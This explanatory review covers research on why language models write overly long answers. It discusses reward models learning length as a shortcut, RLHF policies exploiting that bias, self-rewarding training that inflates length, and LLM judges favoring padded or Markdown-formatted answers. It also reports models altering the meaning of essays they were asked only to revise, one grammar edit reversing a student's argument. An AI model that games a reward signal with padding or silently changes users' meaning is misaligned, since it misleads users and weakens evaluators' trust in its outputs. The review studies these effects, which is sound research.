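A longer answer may contain more facts, or it may explain the same facts at greater length. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tested this with 98 scientific questions and an expert-written report on each. They asked GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with and without extended reasoning) to write five versions of each answer, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher.

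Each version was supposed to be more complex than the last. Panigrahi and August counted characters, measured jargon as the share of words not on a list of 3,000 familiar ones, and used GPT-4.1 to count separate facts. The table shows how often each measure rose at all four steps.

| Measure | Lowest among the models | Highest among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 77% of questions | 100% |
| Share of jargon | 5% | 46% |
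| Number of facts | 14% | 43% |

Requiring an increase at all four steps is a strict standard. At any single step, the number of facts rose for between 57% and 84% of questions, so a longer version usually contained more information. But length increased much more consistently. From GPT-5.1's postdoctoral version to its senior version, the text got longer for 98% of questions, while the share of jargon rose for only 28%.

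Extra length can be justified even when it adds no facts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the term "meta-reason" in one version and added a plain explanation of it in the next. The explanation made the text longer and easier to read, although it was supposed to become harder. The audiences were also similar, and many people would struggle to write differently for a postdoctoral researcher and a senior one. When the audiences ranged from a child to an expert, jargon and facts more often rose consistently, but length was still the most reliable change.

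These prompts named an audience, so they were not vague. The results suggest that models adjust length more easily than the properties that should accompany it. They don't show whether the answers left the topic, because an irrelevant fact would count the same as a relevant one.

### The same subject with a different message

An editor can stay on the subject and still change what the author meant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku edit the same first drafts, with and without the expert's comments, and compared the results with the students' own revisions.

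Given only the general prompt "Revise the essay," all three models replaced more of the vocabulary than the students had. The models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. They also moved the essays' embeddings mostly in the same direction, and further than the students' revisions, which moved them a little in various directions. As a result, the essays the models revised became more alike.

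These changes also occurred in revisions that were shorter than the original. One student's opening paragraph set out the arguments for and against self-driving cars in about 140 words. GPT-5 mini's general revision was about 90 words. It kept the benefits but reduced the list of objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect. The revision stayed on topic, but its argument was less balanced.

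Precise requests led to smaller changes, at least in the embedding scores. When the models had no expert comments and were asked only to correct grammar, the average shift was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. Under a prompt that Abdulhai and colleagues call "minimal", the shifts were 0.347 and 0.240. That label is misleading because the models were told to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, not to make minimal edits. The result shows a large shift under a limit on length, but it can't support the paper's claim that models make large changes even when told to make small ones.

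Expert comments increased the shift under the grammar prompt, understandably, since many of them concerned claims and evidence. But asking for grammar corrections did not guarantee that the meaning would be preserved. One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit kept the conclusion that America is not ready but contradicted it by saying that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

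Abdulhai and colleagues also had people write about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to an assistant. Heavy users of the assistant were 69% more likely to produce a neutral essay than people without access to it. Avoiding a position could count as drifting from the question, though a balanced answer may also be reasonable. The participants chose how heavily to use the assistant, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

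### Do models drift because they read their own earlier answers?

In a normal chat, the model receives the whole conversation, including its own replies, each time it answers. Huang and colleagues tested whether those earlier replies harm later answers. They took real conversations and had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later messages with different amounts of history. One version of the history replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. Another removed the replies and kept only the user's messages.

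Summaries of earlier replies often worked better than the full text, and they cut the median length of new answers by about 25%. Given the full text, models tended to repeat earlier material instead of addressing the latest message. They also carried mistakes forward. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with a method called UMAP, then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP version, which caused a bug in the new code. Without the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code.

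This explains some of the growth in long conversations and some of the errors, but not much topic drift. The judge found answers written with and without the earlier replies about equally on topic, and those written without them were slightly lower in quality. If earlier replies were pulling models off topic, removing them should have made the answers clearly more focused. The test used ordinary messages rather than repeated requests to improve something. A user who writes "improve this" is referring to the earlier answer, so the model needs to see it.

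### Is it extra material or a different topic?

The repeated-improvement experiment gives little support to the idea that vague requests cause the most drift. After one request, all four models' scientific ideas moved further from the originals under "more novel and surprising" than under "make it better", although the difference for GPT-3.5-Turbo was tiny (0.251 versus 0.247). By turn 12, Claude's ideas had a drift score of 0.734 under requests for novelty. Part of that drift comes from following the instruction, since a user who asks for novelty is asking for a different idea. Under "refine", a vague request, the ideas stayed comparatively close to the originals. The models' code grew enormously under vague requests, but its meaning changed little. The models couldn't see the original task in any of these tests, which should have made drifting easier.

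Scope expansion is therefore better supported than topic drift. In clear examples of it, the answers stayed related to the question but included extra material, such as the monitoring system added to the number puzzle and the guide to the Git command's output. The evidence that a vague request makes a model leave the subject altogether is much weaker, and the one direct check found no cases. Changes of emphasis or meaning within the same subject are better documented, but they can also occur in shorter texts.

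The complaint is usually about one stray paragraph in a mostly relevant answer, which a lenient judge and an embedding score could both miss. To find those paragraphs, someone would have to ask a model to "be more helpful" and label each added sentence as necessary, related or off topic relative to the original question, which none of these experiments did.

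## How does training teach a model that helpful means long?

A model can learn to write long answers without its trainers deciding that long answers are better. Raters may slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model can strengthen that preference, and the policy can then write much longer answers than any rater asked for.

### From a rater's choice to a score

Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. The crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Among the comparisons they kept, a reply that won because it had one extra tip therefore counted as much as one that won because the other reply was wrong.

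The workers weren't expected to check facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The reward models trained on their choices had a similar weakness. In one test case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the model says it doesn't know and suggests a search. The other reply gives several confident paragraphs that get the number of electors wrong, and the reward models scored it much higher. That reply is much longer, but it also looks better informed, so this case can't show whether its length or its apparent knowledge raised its score.

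Some of the data did encourage brevity. A message to the workers suggested that they sometimes ask for a very concise reply or a very thorough one, and reward the model for following the instruction.

A reward model usually turns such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. For a prompt x and two answers, A and B, it gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

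P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(x, A)) / [exp(R(x, A)) + exp(R(x, B))]

R is the score. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 0.2 higher it is 55%, and if A scores 1 higher it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces this quantity:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

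The formula doesn't include raters' reasons for their choices. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 55% of the time because it tends to be more complete. A reward model given only word counts would fit those choices best by scoring the longer answer 0.2 higher. A real reward model is given the full text, so it could learn to recognise completeness instead. But recognising completeness takes some knowledge of the subject, while a difference in length is easy to detect in almost any pair.

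In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe length as a shortcut of this kind. Longer answers tend to have the qualities that raters want, so a reward model can predict many choices from length without learning those qualities. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can fit the same preferences, however large the sample.

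### What researchers found in 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from length. They trained versions of Llama-7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack uses votes on answers in technical forums. RLCD contains conversations in which a model was instructed to write both a better and a worse reply.

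| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| How often the reward model picked the preferred answer | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

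For the last row, the researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length and checked how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, it had risen almost not at all, so nearly all of the policy's higher reward came from longer answers. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, but answers there were already close to the maximum length before RLHF, so they had little room to grow.

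The first and third rows show that a slight preference for length among raters can become a strong one in the reward model. WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer only a little more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores for different answers to the same question closely tracked length. Singhal and colleagues measured the reward model's confidence in each comparison during training. For most comparisons it stayed near zero, meaning the model had learned little from them. Where the model was confident, it mostly favored the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on comparisons where people had preferred the shorter one. The model seems to have learned to rely on length from a small number of easy examples. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer predicted the winner, the model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

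Another experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, then compared the resulting policy's answers with those of the model before RLHF. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. The results for the other two datasets were just as close.

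The simulated raters responded to more than length. The length-only policy's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from ordinary RLHF. Taking the longest of eight answers from the original model raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length, while staying close to the original model, led the policy to write more descriptively instead of just padding, in which case some of the extra text was useful.

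Shen and colleagues used the preference data that Anthropic had released, so many of the choices came from raters who had been warned about chatter. Reward still rose with length. The correlation was 0.39 for the reward model based on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca. After RLHF, the answers were 2%, 7% and 34% longer, respectively. Answers lengthened most where the correlation was weakest, so a reward model's correlation with length is a poor guide to how much longer the answers will get.

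These experiments show that models can learn length as a shortcut from several kinds of preference data, including forum votes, which come with no definition of quality. None of the experiments varied how precisely the raters' task was defined, so they don't show whether a clearer definition of "helpful" would have prevented this.

### Do current reward models still favor length?

Longer answers may earn higher rewards because they are better, so a correlation between reward and length does not prove bias. A fairer test changes the length while keeping the answer correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way on school mathematics problems. Four of the models were at or near the top of a public ranking. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171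 words without padding and 477 with it. An unbiased reward model should score the padded and unpadded correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer no more often than chance when the answers were of normal length, but much more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

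Evidence from general questions is less reassuring. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make one feature, such as verbosity, more prominent while changing the rest as little as possible. Overall, four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges preferred the more verbose version in 60.1% of pairs. But the wordier version sometimes added details that some readers would want. In the paper's example, a sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a mention of jogging, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol.

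The study also compared the models' choices with people's. Across five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with those of a reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose responses that exaggerated these features, while the reward model was clearly more likely to choose them. These averages don't show the result for length alone.

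Lamparth and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.316 between reward and length, across five reward models and a set of general requests called AlpacaEval. That average ignores whether each correlation was positive or negative, and it pools answers to different prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. The figure therefore shows that reward and length are still connected, but not that these models reward padding.

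The 2023 findings therefore can't be applied directly to 2026 models. Reward models may now favor long answers, penalize them, or do either depending on the task. These tests used only public reward models, and those behind commercial assistants may behave differently.

### How a small bias can produce a much longer answer

RLHF doesn't simply teach a policy to give the highest-scoring answer. It also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. The policy maximises

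average reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy)

The divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities for different answers have changed. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training could find the best possible policy, written π\*, it would be

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Training takes the probability of each answer y under the reference policy, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β makes the policy favor high-reward answers more strongly.

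The effect on length follows from one further step. Suppose that every token adds λ to the reward and that the rest of the reward has nothing to do with length. Suppose also that the lengths of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². After training, the probability of an answer of length L is proportional to

exp(−(L − μ)² / (2σ²)) × exp(λL / β)

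Completing the square in the exponent shows that this is another bell curve. It has the same variance, but its mean is now

μ + λσ² / β

The average answer has grown by λσ²/β tokens. For example, if λ is 0.002, σ is 100 tokens and β is 0.1, the growth is 0.002 × 10,000 / 0.1, or 200 tokens.

The bias in this example is small. An answer that is 100 tokens longer earns 0.2 more reward, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means raters prefer it 55% of the time. Yet after training, the average answer is longer than about 98% of the model's earlier answers.

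Real training is messier than the formula assumes, because it stops before reaching the best policy, answers have a maximum length, and a reward model may stop favoring extra words at some point. Singhal and colleagues also ran RLHF with a penalty three times as strong, which allows a rough check. According to the formula, answers should then have grown a third as much. On WebGPT, growth fell more than that, from 130 tokens to 20. On Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The formula explains why a small bias can have a large effect, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of that effect.

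When Shen and colleagues trained a model to summarise posts, removing the penalty altogether (lowering β from 0.05 to 0) increased the average summary length from 51 to 220. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries by 58% to 42%.

In the formula, the same bias adds more tokens when the reference policy's answers vary more in length. If a question has one short answer, those answers may all be about the same length. With σ at 10 tokens instead of 100, the bias adds only 2 tokens, while with σ at 200 it adds 800. If answers to vague requests vary more in length, they should therefore grow more, even though the reward model's bias is the same for every request.

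This prediction comes from a simplified formula, and none of these studies tested it. YapBench provides some evidence against it. Most systems wrote more surplus text in response to its requests for a single line of code, which had very short correct answers, than in response to its unclear messages.

### When a model learns from its own judgments

A model can also generate its own preference data. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. An earlier version of the model had written the grades and the reasons for them, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of 5. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model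 to prefer the former, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They then repeated the cycle with the new version of the model.

Average answer length on a standard set of prompts rose from 1,092 to 1,552 after the first round, and to 2,552 after the second. Over the same two rounds, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

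The grading instructions discouraged padding by reserving the fifth point for answers free of "extraneous information". But an answer could earn the first point even if some of its content was irrelevant, the second by addressing a substantial part of the question and the fourth by being comprehensive. A padded answer could therefore score 4, while a short answer that missed part of the question might score 2. From such a pair, the model would learn to prefer the longer answer.

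The answers may also have improved. When Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, they too increasingly preferred the later versions. They acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher scores. They did not train a second model with different grading instructions, so the experiment can't show whether a more precise standard would have kept the answers shorter.

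Later work found similar growth in answer length when training did not limit it. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of preference training without a length penalty produced answers almost three times as long as GPT-4's, some with meaningless repetition. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which extends the self-rewarding method, reports that removing its length control made answers longer and raised the raw win rate.

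### Why would a vague request make things worse?

A general habit of writing long answers should affect precise requests as well as vague ones, so it does not obviously explain why vague requests made code grow about two to four times as much as specific ones in Javaji and colleagues' experiments. The difference has at least two possible explanations.

One explanation is that the model falls back on a learned default. When asked for faster code, it can leave out whatever doesn't improve speed, but a request for better code gives it no clear criterion, so it does what usually earned a high reward in training. If that was adding detail, headings and a summary, it adds them. On this account, the model doesn't need to infer what the user meant. A model whose training had penalised length should respond differently to "be more helpful", perhaps by leaving the answer alone or cutting it.

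The other explanation is that the model's answer covers several readings of the request. A user who asks for better code might want it to be faster, safer or easier to maintain, and if the request doesn't specify which, the model may do all three. This would fit the number puzzle, where "write better code" produced both a faster method and several unrequested features.

A simple constructed model shows when covering everything makes sense. Suppose a request has n equally likely readings, and each needs its own part in the answer. The user wants only one of them. Including the wanted part is worth 1, and every unneeded part costs c, because the user has to read past it. If the answer covers k of the n readings, it includes the wanted part with probability k/n. On average, it also contains k(n − 1)/n unneeded parts. Its expected value is

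(k/n) × [1 − (n − 1)c]

The expression in square brackets is positive when c is below 1/(n − 1). Every added part then raises the value, so the best answer covers all n readings. If c is above 1/(n − 1), every added part lowers the value, and the assistant does better to ask what the user meant instead of answering, provided that asking lowers the value very little.

With five readings, the threshold is 0.25. If each unneeded part subtracts 0.2, covering all five readings is worth 0.2 on average, while guessing at one is worth 0.04. If the penalty rises to 0.3, covering all five is worth −0.2 and guessing at one is worth −0.04, so asking a question is better. The threshold also falls as the number of readings rises. A long answer may therefore be justified when a request is moderately vague, but a question is better when it is extremely vague. In YapBench, Gemini 3 Flash covered several meanings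 of "42", while Olmo 3.1 answered "1" with a question.

When some readings are more likely than others, a part is worth including if the odds that the user wants it exceed c. If c is 0.2, the remark about late March in the Lagos example belongs in the answer when the chance that the user's plans extend into spring is more than one in six. Adding it can be a sensible response to uncertainty, even though many users won't need it.

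A length bias would distort this calculation, because the reward may penalize unneeded text less than a reader would. Suppose an unneeded part of 100 tokens should lower the reward by 0.2 points. A bias of 0.002 points per token would cancel that penalty. With a slightly larger bias, the policy would gain reward by adding such parts to every answer, including answers to perfectly clear questions. So the two explanations can both be true, and a biased reward model would make them harder to tell apart.

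### Do trained models combine several answers into one?

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) gives some evidence that training teaches models to cover more in a single answer. It compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on two sets of open-ended questions: 434 controversial ones, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 more general ones, such as how to manage time better.

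The chat model's answers were about eleven times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the others. They also combined material that the base model had spread over several attempts. For example, when asked what medicine to take for a cold, the base model gave five answers that between them recommended common painkillers, advised rest and fluids, warned about antibiotics and included a useless block of computer data. The chat model's single answer left out the computer data but listed medicines, recommended rest and fluids, and explained that antibiotics don't work against viruses. The advice on rest expanded the scope of the answer, since the question was only about medicine, though the addition was probably welcome.

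On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model more often presented both sides, and its position changed less from one attempt to the next. Lake and colleagues also looked for useful material that the chat model had lost. When a base answer contained something the chat answer didn't, the base answer was usually of low quality.

The several-readings account would predict this pattern, but a learned default toward long answers could also produce it. A model with that default could fill its answers with points it would otherwise have made in separate attempts. The questions were also chosen because they have several valid answers, which a question can have even when its meaning is clear. For example, someone who asks whether talent is inherited may mean only one thing and still need to hear both sides.

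Good answers also didn't have to be so long. On the controversial questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were about a quarter of the length of the Llama chat model's, and GPT-4 rated them 4.37 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.78 for the Llama chat model's. The two Llama models are small and date from 2023. The study didn't vary how clear the questions were, so it can't show that ambiguity caused the broader coverage.

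Bharadwaj and colleagues found a possible reason training might encourage breadth. They tested whether reward models preferred a few specific claims or many general ones on 100 mostly research-related questions. The reward models favored the general version far more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority in over half of the pairs. An answer that touches on many aspects but says little about each could therefore earn a high reward. Such an answer isn't necessarily longer; the vague answer in the paper's example lists several benefits of exercise in one short sentence.

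### How could an experiment separate the two explanations?

An experiment would need to vary the number of plausible readings while keeping the user's request for improvement the same. In the Lagos example, every user could receive the same first answer and reply "be more helpful", then add a sentence that doesn't mention length. Some would say they are phoning a cousin tonight, which rules out plans for the spring. Others would say they have a cousin in Lagos, which leaves the date open.

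If the model is covering several readings, the remark about late March should mostly disappear for the people phoning tonight, whereas a default should produce similar additions for both groups. One example would not be enough to tell which is happening, because a model with a wordy default might still leave out a remark that had become irrelevant. Researchers could use many questions, first asking people to list what each request might mean, then labeling every added passage by the reading it serves. If the model is covering several readings, its answers should have more distinct parts as the number of readings grows, until it replies with a question instead. With a default, the amount of added text should stay about the same, and much of it, such as closing summaries and offers of further help, should serve no particular reading.

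In a second experiment, researchers could train two copies of a model with reward models that differ only in whether they favor length, then give both copies the same vague and precise requests. If vague requests draw longer answers than precise ones because of a default learned from length bias, most of that extra length should disappear in the copy trained without the bias. If the model is hedging between readings of the request, that copy should still cover more readings when the request is vague, though perhaps in fewer words.

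## Do language models used as judges reward length?

A model asked to judge which of two answers is "more helpful" is working with an undefined criterion, just like a model told to be more helpful. If the judge rates answers as more helpful when they are more thorough, it will tend to favor longer ones.

### Comparing two answers and scoring one

A judge can pick the better of two answers or sometimes declare a tie (pairwise judging), or it can score one answer on its own (single-answer judging). A single-answer judge needs some idea of what a 7 out of 10 looks like, while a pairwise judge only needs to find a difference between the answers. Length is one of the easiest differences to find.

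Scoring answers and comparing them directly can give different results. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored both answers to each question, with average gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When they compared the answers directly, they still chose winners, but often chose differently when asked again. A direct comparison can also reveal a real difference that the scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally, although a reference measure rated one answer higher. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it almost always chose a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

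Pairwise judging can therefore pick up differences in quality that scores miss. But if two answers are equally good, a slight preference for length may decide the winner.

### Early evidence and a statistical correction

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative prompts, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it. Longer blog posts may simply be better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with people's, using preference data that Anthropic had released. This time they asked GPT-4 which assistant was more helpful. They measured its bias as

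bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer answer)

The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Both models disagreed with people much more often when people had chosen the shorter answer.

Human raters' mistakes could explain part of this. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs and people choose wrongly 30% of the time. A judge that is always right would then disagree with people in 39% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and 22% of the pairs where they chose the longer one, which would give it a bias score of 0.17 even though it has no bias.

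*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a model could exploit a judge's preference for length. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 test requests, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

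Their correction uses a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

P(model's answer preferred) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term measures how good the model is in general, and the instruction term represents how hard each request is for the baseline. In the middle term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the model's results. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer than the baseline, more words make little difference.

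After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to estimate how often the judge would have preferred the model if both answers had been equally long. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, standard and detailed versions. The correlation between the test's ranking of 38 models and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

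The correction did not entirely remove the effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

The length correction also removes some preferences that people share with the judge. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) reported that people preferred GPT-4's deliberately concise answers to its normal ones only 10.8% of the time. The judge's win rate for the concise answers was similar before correction, at 16.0%, but rose to 35.2% after it. These results don't show that the correction fails at its own task, because it estimates a choice between answers of equal length, while people were comparing answers of different lengths.

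Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, chosen from five bands between 0 and 1,000 words. With this method, the judge's win rates were within about one percentage point of people's. Researchers still use statistical corrections for length, for example in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026).

### What happens when the extra text adds nothing?

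Padding an answer tests the effect of length more directly than a regression does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran this test on five judges in spring 2025.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. It then expanded them from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair of short and long answers a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1.

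Soumik also tested formatting by pairing plain prose with the same content in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. A positive score in the last column of the table means the judge preferred Markdown.

| Judge | Length bias, basic prompt | Length bias, step-by-step reasoning | Length bias, reasoning with rubric and order swap | Markdown bias, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
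| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

With the basic prompt, three judges preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. These figures, which are based on the answers' actual lengths, contradict a summary passage in the paper that says all five judges preferred conciseness.

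With only 50 pairs, the scores have a margin of error of up to ±0.28, so Claude's −0.12 may not reflect a real preference. Some pairs are also flawed. Soumik notes that in 16 of the 50, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the one without padding.

As a control, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length. With the basic prompt, the judges correctly preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude got all 25 right, so its slight preference for the shorter answer in the padding test doesn't reflect a general bias against long answers.

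Formatting had a larger effect than length for every judge except Llama. Two people who compared 30 of the same pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time. The comparison was small, and one of the two people was Soumik, but it suggests that a judge could reward an "improved" answer for its new headings and bullet points even if its content hadn't changed.

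Soumik also tried a rubric in which the judge scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 each, then gave a separate verdict. For the padded pairs, Soumik reports results for the rubric only in combination with step-by-step reasoning and a second comparison with the order of the answers reversed. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie.

This combination increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges and reduced it in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase is more surprising because the extra ties should have pulled the scores towards zero. The rubric may not be the cause, though. GPT-4o's score had already risen from −0.04 to +0.26 with step-by-step reasoning alone, and adding the rubric and the swap raised it only to +0.28. Still, two of the rubric's criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, could lead a judge to favor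 a longer answer.

The same combination improved agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a standard set of conversations. Claude's agreement rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often overall while becoming more likely to favor padded answers.

### Do judges released in 2026 still prefer longer answers?

Newer judges seem to rate padded answers lower. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and two older models. The judge prompt listed the usual six factors, including helpfulness and level of detail, and instructed the judge to ignore length.

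The test used 500 questions on mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded one answer in each pair with redundant sentences. For a question about the price of a pen, the padded answer contained the same arithmetic but added phrases such as "interestingly enough". The researchers counted how often the judge changed its verdict after the padding, and subtracted how often it changed its verdict when given the original prompt again.

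All five 2026 judges were biased against padding under the researchers' definition, which required clear evidence that padding the clearer answer changed more than 5 verdicts per 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favored padded answers. Stroganov's experiment had provided some earlier evidence of this change, since GPT-5.1 often preferred the more concise answers in a blind comparison.

A judge that stops preferring an answer once it is padded may be right. The better answer in each pair was better because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so the other answer may have become the better one. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that current judges reward any extra words.

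Tests that pad only the worse answer have a weakness, because a judge that dislikes padding will do well on them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, used such a test on seven judges from 2024 and 2025. They doubled the length of an answer with a subtle error and counted a judge as robust on a pair only if it chose the correct answer both before and after. On 245 difficult pairs, the best and worst judges were 74.1 percentage points apart. But a judge that missed the error in the unpadded version also failed, so the gap reflects differences in accuracy as well as in sensitivity to length.

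Tests on ordinary, unpadded answers give mixed results. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. For Llama 3.3-70B, which had the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test, it was 0.0011.

These two results can both be correct. Longer answers in MT-Bench may be more complete in some pairs and rambling in others, and these effects could cancel out. A correlation so close to zero is still a little surprising, since people often choose the longer answer in preference data. If those answers were better, even an unbiased judge would tend to choose them. Norman and colleagues used a single judge prompt and warn against assuming that the result applies elsewhere.

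In the medical evaluation *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an answer twice as long as another to the same question ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 higher on the rubric when the same judge graded both. In conversations with six turns, the difference was three places. The researchers didn't pad these answers, so the longer ones may have contained more useful medical advice. However, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers had no advantage in rubric scores.

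Wording alone can sway even judges that assess answers about images. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), some judges strongly preferred a wordier version of an answer even though its meaning was the same.

### Do judges reward information instead of length?

Hu and colleagues argue that judges value information, and that longer answers win because they usually contain more of it. They divide the quality of an answer into two parts:

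quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of offensive language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues estimate it with conditional entropy, which roughly measures how much an answer adds beyond what the question determines.

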